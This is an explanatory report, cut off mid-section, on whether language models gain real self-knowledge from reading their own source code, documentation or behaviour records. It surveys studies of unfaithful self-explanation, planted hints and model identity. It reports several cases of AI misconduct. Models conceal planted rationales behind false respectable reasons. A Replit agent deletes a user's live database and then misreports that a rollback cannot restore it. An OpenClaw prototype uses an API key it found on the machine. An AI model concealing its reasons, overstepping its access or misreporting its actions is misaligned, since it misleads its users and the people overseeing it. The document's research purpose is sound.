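# Whether reading its own code or documentation gives an AI system self-knowledge

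## What a language model can read about itself

A language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time, and it can also read text about itself. A developer can give it its own source code, a description of its design or a log of how it behaved in tests, and then ask it to explain its behavior. Researchers disagree about whether the explanation reflects knowledge of that particular model or is a plausible story that any system could tell after reading the same material.

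A small arithmetic error shows where the difficulty lies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, sometimes claims that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Whether it does so depends on the layout of the question. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tried several layouts. When the question stood alone with the word "Answer" after it, the model got it right every time; when the same question carried the label Q and the reply the label A, the model got it wrong every time. (Sandoval reports a thousand runs of each, but at a setting where the model always picks its likeliest next word, so a thousand runs carry hardly more information than one.)

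Suppose someone pastes the model's architecture description into the prompt, including its 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, and asks why it chose 9.11 over 9.8. The model could easily give a fluent answer, such as that language models handle a number as a string of digits, and 11 looks larger than 8. This hypothesis is plausible, and Sandoval cites experiments that support it. But the architecture description contains no evidence for it, and the hypothesis alone can't explain why the model compares the same numbers correctly in the other layout.

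Sandoval looked for the cause by intervening in the computation. Copying the output of the attention step in layer 10 from a correct run into an incorrect one removed the error, while copying at layer 9 or 11 instead did not. Copying the layer 10 output in the opposite direction produced the error in a run that had been correct. This is one author's preprint, and it is uncertain how widely the result applies. Of the five pairs of numbers it covers, the model got two wrong in the Q-and-A layout, and the copying fixed only one of those. Even so, the correct explanation has to include something that happens differently inside the model in the two layouts, and the architecture description is the same for both.

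### How a model produces a word

A language model's source code is ordinary program text that specifies a sequence of operations. The program cuts the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on. A second step uses simple units called neurons to transform each list separately. After the final layer, the program converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts over. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass.

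The code does not contain the weights, which are the numbers that these operations multiply by. This Llama has about eight billion of them, and training set their values. Activations are the temporary numbers computed while the model processes a particular text. Most of them are gone once the next token is out, but the program caches some of the attention step's results for earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. So when a user asks "why did you say that?", the model has only the wording of its earlier answer and the cached numbers from processing that answer, besides any documents in the prompt. If the cache is gone, the program can recompute it from the text. Whether a model can use those numbers to report accurately how the answer arose is one of the main points in dispute.

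Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of text. It changes a model's weights but not its code. *Weight Patching* (2026) relies on this when it compares base versions of Llama with versions that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. The two share an architecture, so the differences in their behaviour must come from the weights. The same architecture description can therefore be fully accurate for two models that behave quite differently.

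A language model can also read about the text and software around it. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, usually containing instructions and background. A scaffold is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026. United Nations University describes its core as a single long-running process that sits between the user's messaging apps, the tools and an external language model.

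OpenClaw is also the best-known case of a system with access to its own source code. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, the project's creator, Peter Steinberger, says of his agent that "it knows what his source code is", as well as where its documentation is and which model it runs on. The agent has this information because its prompt, according to OpenClaw's documentation page *System prompt*, includes the location of the documentation and source files on disk and a line giving the host machine, operating system and model name. Steinberger describes users who disliked a feature and told the agent to change it, which it did by editing its own software. This ability is useful, but the phrase "its own source code" can easily hide the fact that the code belongs to the scaffold. The language model that reads the code runs elsewhere, and its weights are not among these files.

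### Five kinds of self-documentation

In this report, self-documentation means text or code that describes a system and is available to that system in its prompt, through a tool or in its training data. Its five kinds differ in how closely they describe what the model is doing at the moment.

A language model's source code gives the operations it performs, and an architecture description gives sizes, such as the number of layers and attention heads, the length of the vectors, and the size of the vocabulary. Both are complete before any conversation begins, and neither changes with a user's question.

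Developer documentation is a looser category that includes system cards (the reports on testing and known weaknesses that developers publish with a model), behaviour specifications (developers' descriptions of how the model ought to act), and system prompts. Most of this is also fixed in advance, and a specification describes intended behaviour, which the trained model may not match. System prompts are a partial exception. OpenClaw assembles a new one for every run from stable text and current facts, such as which tools are available and whether the agent is working inside a restricted environment. These facts are about the scaffold, and they can be incomplete. By default, OpenClaw cuts any workspace file longer than 20,000 characters before inserting it, and adds an instruction for the model to open the file itself. Helper agents also get a shorter prompt than the main agent, so two copies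 of the same model on the same computer can have different self-documentation.

The fourth kind is a record of measured behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compiled such records for twelve model configurations on nine tests. In the sycophancy test, a model answers an exam question correctly, the user pushes back, and the researchers count how often the model gives up its correct answer in each subject. The resulting rates describe the model as it was on the day of the test, under the prompts used.

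A log of the current session is also a record, and a much more recent one. Steinberger describes sending a voice message to an early prototype that he had built to handle only text and images. It replied anyway. By its own account, the file had no extension, so it inspected the header, recognised an audio format, converted the file and sent it to OpenAI for transcription with a key it found on the machine. Each of those steps is a command recorded in the session's text, which the model can reread and anyone else can check. The text would not show what led the model to inspect the header.

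Of the things a language model can read about itself, only readouts of its activations derive from the computation itself. Some tools label individual neurons in plain language. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* presents Monitor, an interface that uses such labels to investigate puzzling behaviour, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces chains of influence from neuron to neuron. Other tools are models trained to turn activations into sentences, like the "Activation Oracles" discussed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). By 2026, Neuronpedia, an open platform for this research, offered several such tools to the public.

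Sandoval's study contains a simpler readout, the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama's 32 layers, the right and wrong runs looked alike until layer 25, where the right run ranked "9" first while the wrong run gave "both" a probability of 36.5 per cent and "9" only 0.3 per cent. A model given this record might well place its error at layer 25. Yet transplanting whole layers around that point produced gibberish, and the repair that worked was fifteen layers earlier. The readout correctly showed where the difference became visible, but was misleading about where it came from. Also, by the time a readout has become text in a prompt, the forward pass it describes is over, and reading it starts a new pass with its own activations.

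### Three kinds of question

How much a document helps a model answer a question about itself depends on the question. Some questions are about configuration, such as how many layers the model has. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32, and a model with the architecture description in its prompt only has to copy the number. *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection* (2025) raises the possibility that a model might answer such questions without a document, and notes that humans cannot do the equivalent, since people learned about neurons by examining brains from outside.

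A model may supply details about itself even when it has no document to draw on. In *Another Blueprint In The Wall*, Khadangi (2026) asked six recent models, in ten sessions each, about the limits of their present architecture and the design they would prefer, and then pressed for more. The replies came to include equations, exact dimensions and wiring diagrams, although the conversation had added no evidence about how the models were built. The prompts invited the models to imagine a successor, so this was not a clean test of self-description. It is still a reason to check any confident figure a model gives about itself against the developer's document.

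Questions of behaviour concern what the model does or would do, such as how often it would give way to pushback. When Blandfort and Pawar asked a larger Llama, with 70 billion weights, this question, it answered 0 per cent for every exam subject, although the measured rates varied by subject. A record of the measured rates could have corrected this answer, but a description of the model's architecture could not. For subjects missing from the record, the model would still have to extrapolate.

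Documentation helps least with questions of mechanism, which ask what produced a given output. The 9.11 case is one of these. The architecture description gives the number of layers but doesn't explain what layer 10 does with a question in Q-and-A form. A record of test results would establish that the error happens without giving its cause. Models still answer such questions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that the explanations models give on request are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

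Other writers use slightly different categories. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) separates descriptions of behaviour from descriptions of mechanism and leaves out configuration (the date is Li's own, though the essay discusses papers from 2025). *Position* (2026) adds a model's uncertainty, as in "My accuracy on math questions is about 70%", and the effects of fine-tuning on its weights. A claim about accuracy counts as behaviour here, since someone can check it by marking the model's answers. The effects of fine-tuning can be behaviour or mechanism, depending on whether one asks what changed in the model's conduct or what changed inside it.

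### Having the documents and understanding oneself

Self-understanding is the ability to use knowledge of oneself to explain and predict one's own behaviour correctly, including in cases the documents do not mention. That last condition distinguishes self-understanding from merely having the documents. A model that repeats "32 layers" from its prompt has so far shown only that it has self-documentation.

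Sandoval's data suggest a better test. Llama's prompt could include a note that it wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.8 in the Q-and-A layout, followed by a question about whether it will make the same mistake with 8.7 and 8.12. Llama gets the second pair right in that layout, but an attentive reader of the note would predict a mistake because the pairs look alike. A model that consistently predicted such exceptions would have information that the note did not supply. A further test would be whether a different model with the same note could predict them as well. Few researchers have run tests of this form with documents in the prompt. Most of the experiments study models that explain themselves unaided or after special training, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of reading.

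There are three competing views of how to interpret the evidence. According to the first, a model's self-explanation is narration that the model assembles from its training and its prompt. When it names a cause, it confabulates, meaning that it gives a sincere-sounding explanation without access to the real one. According to the second, it does not matter how a system learned a fact about itself as long as it can use the fact to get its own behaviour right, much as a patient learns about her own heart from a cardiogram. The third view reserves the word self-knowledge for reports that depend, through some form of introspection, on the states they describe, so a model reading about its own activations is in no better position than another model reading the same text. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* collects several rival definitions of introspection.

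## The case that self-explanation is plausible narration

The view that self-explanation is narration starts from how a model learns to give explanations. For most of its training, a model predicts the next token in a vast amount of text, much of it written by people. That text is full of reasons for verdicts, diagnoses and calculations, so the model learns which reasons tend to accompany which decisions. The text holds no record of the model's own activations. Later stages of training reward replies that human or automated graders rate highly. A grader can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but usually can't compare it with the computation behind the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) name this pressure towards coherent, helpful replies, along with models' tendency to agree with their users, among the reasons self-explanations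 are so convincing. Some researchers do train models on explanations they have checked, but holders of the narration view regard that as the exception and say that in an ordinary model, a match between an explanation and the real cause is a by-product.

### One more run of the same program

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues from the way the program runs. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the program runs again, choosing one token after another to suit the request, just as it did for the output. Explanations from established tools such as LIME depend instead on what the system did. LIME varies an input many times, records how the system's output changes, and reports which parts of the input made the most difference.

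Sarkar holds that a real explanation of mechanism must draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the output. If the model has no access to these while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the wording of both, but in his view it does not connect the explanation to the process that produced the answer. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

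Users may mistake an explanation for an independent check. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and named two legal databases that supposedly held them.

Sarkar's conclusion assumes that nothing about the earlier computation is available. Cached attention results may be an exception, and Sarkar does not show that models fail to use them. Also, an explanation that doesn't draw on the mechanism can still be true. Someone who sees a neighbour leave with an umbrella and says the neighbour expects rain will usually be right, without access to the neighbour's mind. Sarkar accepts that exoplanations may be correct, but denies that a model's statements about its own output deserve more trust than the output itself.

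Psychologists have raised a similar doubt about people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right about 40 per cent of the time and the pair on the far left only 12 per cent. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who knew only the situation tended to guess the reasons participants gave.

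Nisbett and Wilson's account allows for true reports. When the real cause of a choice is also the plausible one, the participant and the outsider both identify it correctly. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people can often say what they were attending to or what they intended, even if they can't observe the process that led to the choice. This work isn't evidence about language models, but it shows that a fluent, sincere explanation can be wrong. It also suggests that self-explanations should be compared with those of an outsider who has the same information.

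### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have compared a model's explanation with a trace of its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable stand-in made of "features", patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. Then they traced which features influenced which others.

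The trace contained two parallel paths. One dealt with approximate size, and in this path features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated features for a sum in the low nineties. The other dealt only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, giving a sum that ends in 5. Late in the computation, the two results combined to give 95, the number of about the right size that ends in 5.

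When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Schools teach this method, and text for learners often explains it. Nothing in the traced paths corresponded to carrying a one. The explanation justifies the answer well, since carrying does give 95, but it is wrong about how the model got there. Almost any other model would say the same after seeing the sum, so the explanation contains no information specific to Claude.

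The stand-in only approximates the model, and a trace of this kind leaves out part of the computation. The result also concerns a sum that the model does in its activations, without writing any steps. If Claude had written out a long addition column by column and then explained it, the same schoolbook account would have fairly described the written steps, and Claude could have produced it by reading those steps.

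### Causes that researchers planted

A single sum could be unrepresentative, so researchers have measured how often a model's stated reasons leave out a real cause. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, and pick out the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Since the hint is the only difference, it probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

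Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some of their prompts, the position of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others someone suggested an answer. The models shifted towards the favoured answer, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern or the suggestion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their working at length, usually called thinking, before each answer. They used six types of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

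Young then ran the same six types of hint on twelve models whose weights are public, using 498 exam questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. So the two low figures from 2025 do not describe reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the reasoning. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models are meaningless.

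A model's answer often omits things the model wrote in its thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the thinking contained words referring to the hint but the answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5 per cent. Keyword matching is crude because a model can mention a hint without treating it as a reason, but chance differences in wording can't explain such a large imbalance.

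This pattern supports the narration view's claim that models imitate human explanations, but it creates a difficulty for the claim that they do so because they can't access their own workings. The hint was in the prompt, and in most cases the model had also referred to it in its written reasoning, so it had all the text it needed to write "I followed the professor's suggestion." Lack of access to weights and activations therefore can't explain the omission. More likely, the model learned to justify exam answers from people, who cite chemistry or history and leave out the tip-off. Nor does mentioning the hint show that a model can observe its own workings, since anyone who read the prompt could guess that the hint mattered.

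Models may also be selective about which influences they mention. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote reasons directly into models' thinking, such as a reason to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. The models mostly complied, but when asked afterwards why Einstein was missing, they usually gave an unrelated, respectable reason. They disclosed the inserted rationale more often when it sounded reasonable than when it was hateful, and the largest Qwen model tested disclosed the reasonable kind most of the time.

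Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. They also report that activation patterns associated with deception and sycophancy were strong while the models wrote the false explanations, but this correlation doesn't show what caused the explanations. Concealment differs from confabulation because a model can conceal a cause only if it has some information about it. Which of the two occurred depends partly on whether the prompt for the follow-up question still included the earlier thinking, which chat software often removes between turns.

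Planted hints are artificial, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the method stops working as models improve, because researchers have nothing to measure when a model ignores the hints. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, avoid this problem by looking for influences that are already there. They had seven models make decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A separate language model read a few of the applications and proposed attributes that might affect the decisions. The researchers then produced paired versions of each application, with and without the attribute.

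Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it an insurmountable problem in the rejection and outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped between paired applications, it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of its responses.

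Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model can change its answer when someone removes a comma, so one flipped decision proves little about its cause. In the loan experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues guarded against this by comparing flips in the two directions. These should roughly balance if the added sentence were only noise, and they did not. However, the effects are small. Most of the approved applications would have been approved with or without the sentence, and for those an explanation that leaves out religion may be accurate. To recognise an exception, the model would need to know what it would have done with a different application. The models also cited many of the attributes. Of the model-attribute pairs in the main results that did not qualify as hidden biases, 83 per cent failed because the model had openly given the attribute as a reason.

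### Detail without evidence

A model can also produce a convincing account of how it is built. Khadangi ran sixty sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, and the resulting designs were strikingly similar. Most had a persistent internal workspace, a variable amount of computation, structured memory, specialist modules, a checking stage and a rule for when to stop. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that it could not inspect its full implementation, then specified a preferred system with 128 working slots, four core blocks and a limit of 32 rounds. Typically, only one or two of the ten sessions with each model were this detailed.

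A simpler explanation for the similarity is that the models read the same research, since Khadangi can point to public work for nearly every component. If the similarity came from knowledge of real architectures, competing companies would have to share the same unpublished design, or plans for one. The designs also depended on the wording of the prompts, which described an imagined audience that included children. When Khadangi removed this detail, the designs varied much more from session to session. A report based on how the model was really built should not change so much with the imagined audience.

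The study has clear limits. Khadangi is the only author and judged the similarity of the designs qualitatively. The models also invented much of the material on request, and often labelled it as invented. Outsiders can't check most claims about the present systems because the companies have not published the details. Still, the models added detail without further evidence, and Khadangi worries that readers will remember the equations and diagrams but forget the caveat that came before them.

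In July 2025, a deployed system made a more consequential mistake about itself. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. *The Register* reported that month that the agent told him a rollback could not recover the data, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. The agent would not have needed introspection to get this right, because its claim concerned the software around the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, which seems to be what it needed to answer correctly.

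### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

Cases like these show that models often give false accounts of themselves by default, but not that every account is worthless or that a model could not do better under other conditions. One way to judge an explanation's value is to test whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a successful prediction. Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that returns a random number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. One hypothesis was that the input names, "max" and "min", caused the error. If so, neutral names would remove it, and when the researchers substituted "a" and "b", wrong answers fell from 26 out of 30 to 1 out of 30. The hypothesis came from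 another model that ran experiments on Gemma, not from Gemma itself, but anyone can test a self-explanation in the same way.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no general knowledge questions. These judges saw the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Explanations helped both groups. Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of the two language-model judges and by about 15 for the stronger. Reasoning written before the answer and justifications written after it differed little in their effect. Judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to answer. More importantly, the experiment does not separate information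 about the model itself from information that any sensible explanation of the answer would have supplied.

Mayne and colleagues included that comparison. They gave 18 models short descriptions drawn mostly from real datasets, such as a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's judgement on a similar case that differed in one or two details. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

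(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

An explanation that raises predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent gains 9 of the 30 percentage points available, so it scores 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. Average scores by subject ranged from 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes.

To see whether the source of the explanation mattered, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families:

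| Model family | Score with own explanation | Score with another family's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

Both sides can use these results. The advantage is consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn about itself in a way that an observer with the same evidence cannot. But 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another source. The predictors therefore benefited mostly from a reasonable story about why someone would give that answer, as we would expect if self-explanation is plausible narration.

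The remaining few points need not come from introspection either. Some of the models may have drawn on their written reasoning, although the Gemma models, which produce no separate reasoning, also had an advantage. The same learned associations may also shape both the decision and the explanation. A model that strongly associates cholesterol with heart disease will tend to base its decision on cholesterol and cite it as the reason, without consulting any trace of how it decided. Its explanation would then carry information about that model in particular but would still be narration. Other comparisons have found almost no self-advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same evidence about one of them and found that the other model predicted it as well as it predicted itself. Blandfort and Pawar measured a self-advantage of only 0.02 in correlation.

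Between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation in a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, although a reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

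There is also some evidence that ordinary training makes explanations more accurate. Mayne and colleagues applied their measure to successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, and found what they treat as preliminary evidence that explanations may become more faithful in the later phases of training. If this result holds, training improves the match between explanation and behaviour, though still as a by-product.

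Explaining one decision is easier than describing oneself in general. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked ten models to describe themselves, then put each description into the prompts of other models to see whether they would make the same choices as the model that wrote it. The test used 110 choices, such as between a memorable rounded figure and the exact one. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a fresh copy of a model scored 0.979 against the original, and unrelated models scored about 0.89 against each other. On average, the self-descriptions did not raise the scores between models, whether they ran to 100 words or 2,000. In one pairing, GLM-4.5-Air's score against DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.886 to 0.831 after it read DeepSeek-V3's self-description.

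The readers could imitate the author, since a plain list of the author's answers brought them to about 0.96. But the difficulty may be in compressing a set of preferences into prose rather than in introspection, because descriptions that models wrote from a record of the author's actual choices did no better. Babu and colleagues also point out that a description can be accurate without being usable as instructions.

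Self-descriptions did help in one condition, where the researchers gave models an explicit policy of about 150 words stating what to prefer and then asked them to describe themselves. Other models that read these descriptions moved 0.185 closer to the describing model's choices, nearly as much as the 0.198 they moved after reading the policy itself. The assigned preferences left more room for improvement than the models' own did, so comparing the two is not entirely fair. Still, the models wrote descriptions that others could use when their preferences had already been given to them as text.

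## The case that reading about oneself can yield self-knowledge

A patient who looks at a scan of her heart may learn that one of the valves leaks. She has never felt the leak, and the cardiologist who reads the same scan knows at least as much about it as she does, but it would be odd to deny that she now knows something about herself. On the documentary view of self-knowledge, a language model can likewise know something about itself from reading a text, even if another model could have learned it from the same text.

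### How people learn about their own minds

A heart may be the wrong comparison, because people seem to know their own thoughts without consulting evidence. But some psychologists and philosophers think this appearance is misleading. In 1993 the psychologist Alison Gopnik drew on experiments in which three-year-olds open a sweet box and find pencils inside. When asked what another child will expect to find in the closed box, they tend to answer "pencils". They tend to give the same answer when asked what they themselves had expected, although a minute earlier they had expected sweets. Gopnik concluded that children work out their own beliefs with the same theory of the mind that they apply to other people. She thought adults do so too, but with so much practice that the inference feels like direct perception.

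The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended a related account in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He allows that people have fairly direct access to what they see, hear and imagine, but argues that they must interpret this material, along with their behaviour and circumstances, to find out what they believe or have decided. On his view, a person has more evidence about herself than about other people, including her inner speech, but she interprets it with the same faculty she uses to understand them.

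*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) lists several forms such interpretation could take. A person might rationalise something she has just done, simulate what she would do next, or talk to herself about the situation. A language model can do something similar in its written reasoning.

These inferential accounts are controversial, and many philosophers still hold that people have immediate access to at least some of their mental states. But if the accounts are right, a belief can be self-knowledge even if its source is indirect, since much of what people know about themselves comes from indirect sources. Not every inference about oneself is knowledge, however. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment were also interpreting their own behaviour, and they got its cause wrong.

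So the documentary view needs four conditions to separate knowledge from a lucky or borrowed statement. The document has to be accurate. The model has to have some reason to trust it, know that the document is about itself, and be able to apply it to cases the document does not mention. The heart patient normally meets all four conditions. Hospital scans are mostly reliable, she knows they are, this one has her name on it, and she can work out that a steep hill will probably leave her breathless.

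### The shopper with the torn sack

The easiest of these conditions to overlook is knowing that the document is about oneself. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher John Perry, who recalls in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) that he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit of the aisle, and Perry eventually realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart.

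Before Perry realized that he was the shopper with the torn sack, he already believed, correctly, that this shopper was making a mess. *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, a teaching handout by Sider, points out that something in Perry's beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. Perry's answer is that he came to believe "I am making a mess", and that no description of the shopper could replace the "I". Even "John Perry is making a mess" would not have stopped him if he had forgotten that he was John Perry.

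In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) retells a case from Hector-Neri Castañeda that is closer to reading a document. A soldier performs heroic deeds in a battle, then loses his memory through an injury. In Castañeda's version, he later studies the hero's career and becomes an expert on it without realising that he is the hero. Everything he has read is accurate, and he has good reason to trust it. He knows a great deal about the person he is, but in the ordinary sense he has learned nothing about himself.

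*The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021), an expanded version of a 1990 essay, denies that a person generally needs "I" thoughts in order to act. System prompts give this some support, since a model can follow the instruction "spell out a word before counting its letters" without any belief about which system it is. The objection matters less for explanation and prediction. A model that reads "GLM-4.5 often miscounts letters" can't use the sentence to predict its own answers unless it connects GLM-4.5 with itself.

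### Models that mistake their own identity

Models have often failed to make this connection. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about identity, and seven misstated who they were or where they came from. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to provoke such mistakes, and the models that named the wrong maker mostly named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

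Without that kind of pressure, newer models usually name their own model family correctly. For *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine gave the right family every time. The tenth, GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, identified itself as Claude in half of its answers.

A model's family name is often not enough to identify the right document, because developers publish system cards for particular versions. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, questioned four reasoning models 320 times without a system prompt. The models named their family in 314 replies, but never their exact version. If such a model searched the web for its system card, it could easily read its predecessor's instead and describe weaknesses it no longer had.

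Bai and colleagues found a mistake very like Perry's. They showed each model a text and a list of ten models, including the model itself, and asked which of them had written the text. In one piece of written reasoning, GPT-5 rejected its own name, "gpt-5", on the grounds that OpenAI had not released such a model. This was presumably true when its training data were collected.

Overall, the models identified about 10 per cent of the texts correctly, no better than chance, and at least 94 per cent of their guesses named a model from the GPT or Claude families. Some of their reasoning relied on false generalisations. For example, GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because Claude supposedly likes the phrase "not merely", but the text was by Gemini, which used that phrase more than any other model in the test. The reliability of an inference about oneself or others depends on the accuracy of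 the general beliefs behind it, which is a reason to supply accurate documents.

### What one line in the prompt can correct

Lehr and colleagues also measured how much a single line of documentation changes a model's answers about itself. They gave models no system prompt and asked leading questions such as "which version of Claude are you?" GPT-4o routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0, and denied being Claude only once in 20 attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash also usually accepted that it was Claude. In ChatGPT's web interface, where a system prompt apparently names the model, GPT-4o corrected the questioner every time.

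The researchers then added one line to the prompt, stating either the model's true identity or a rival's. The models had to pair each word in a list with one of two model names. Some words referred to oneself ("I", "mine") and others to someone else ("they", "theirs"). The table gives the share of pairings that linked the model's real name with the self.

| Model tested | Rival | Prompt gave its true identity | Prompt gave the rival's identity |
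|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 98.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 81.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 76.9% | 4.3% |

The true line worked well, which supports the documentary view, but the false line worked about as well in three of the four comparisons. It is also hard to tell from word pairings whether a model treats the line as a fact or as a role to play. Lehr and colleagues argue against role play because the models still preferred whichever name they had received when the prompt also told them to be neutral and unbiased. But a model could follow that instruction, or fail to follow it, while still playing the role.

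A model can learn who it is from a true line in its system prompt, even if it would have believed a false one, as long as developers normally put true statements there. Similarly, the patient would probably believe another woman's scan if the hospital had put her name on it, but her belief still counts as knowledge when the scan is hers, because hospitals seldom mix scans up. It is reasonable to assume that a line giving the date or the available tools is true. The assumption is weaker for names, because companies often give an assistant a made-up name and personality. GPT-4o had little reason to accept that it was Claude, since it did so merely because a user's question assumed it.

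A more careful reader would check the document against other evidence, and some evidence about a model's identity remains even when its prompt is misleading. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method for identifying models from one-word answers. The method compared 14 models' answers to 31 questions with profiles of 94 models. When each model answered every question four times, the method identified it correctly in 94 per cent of trials under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and in 91 per cent under a prompt that named the assistant Ava. A model with access to such profiles and a record of its own answers could in principle discover that it was not really "Ava". This would be documentary knowledge, since any outsider could make the same comparison.

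### Explaining a miscounted letter

Even a trustworthy document about the right model may not support everything the model infers from it. Chatbots were once notorious for claiming that "strawberry" contains two r's. Suppose a model makes this mistake, and its documentation explains that it receives text as tokens that often cover several letters. Its tokenizer, the program that divides the text, splits this word into "straw" and "berry". When the user asks what went wrong, the model replies that it miscounted because it reads tokens instead of letters.

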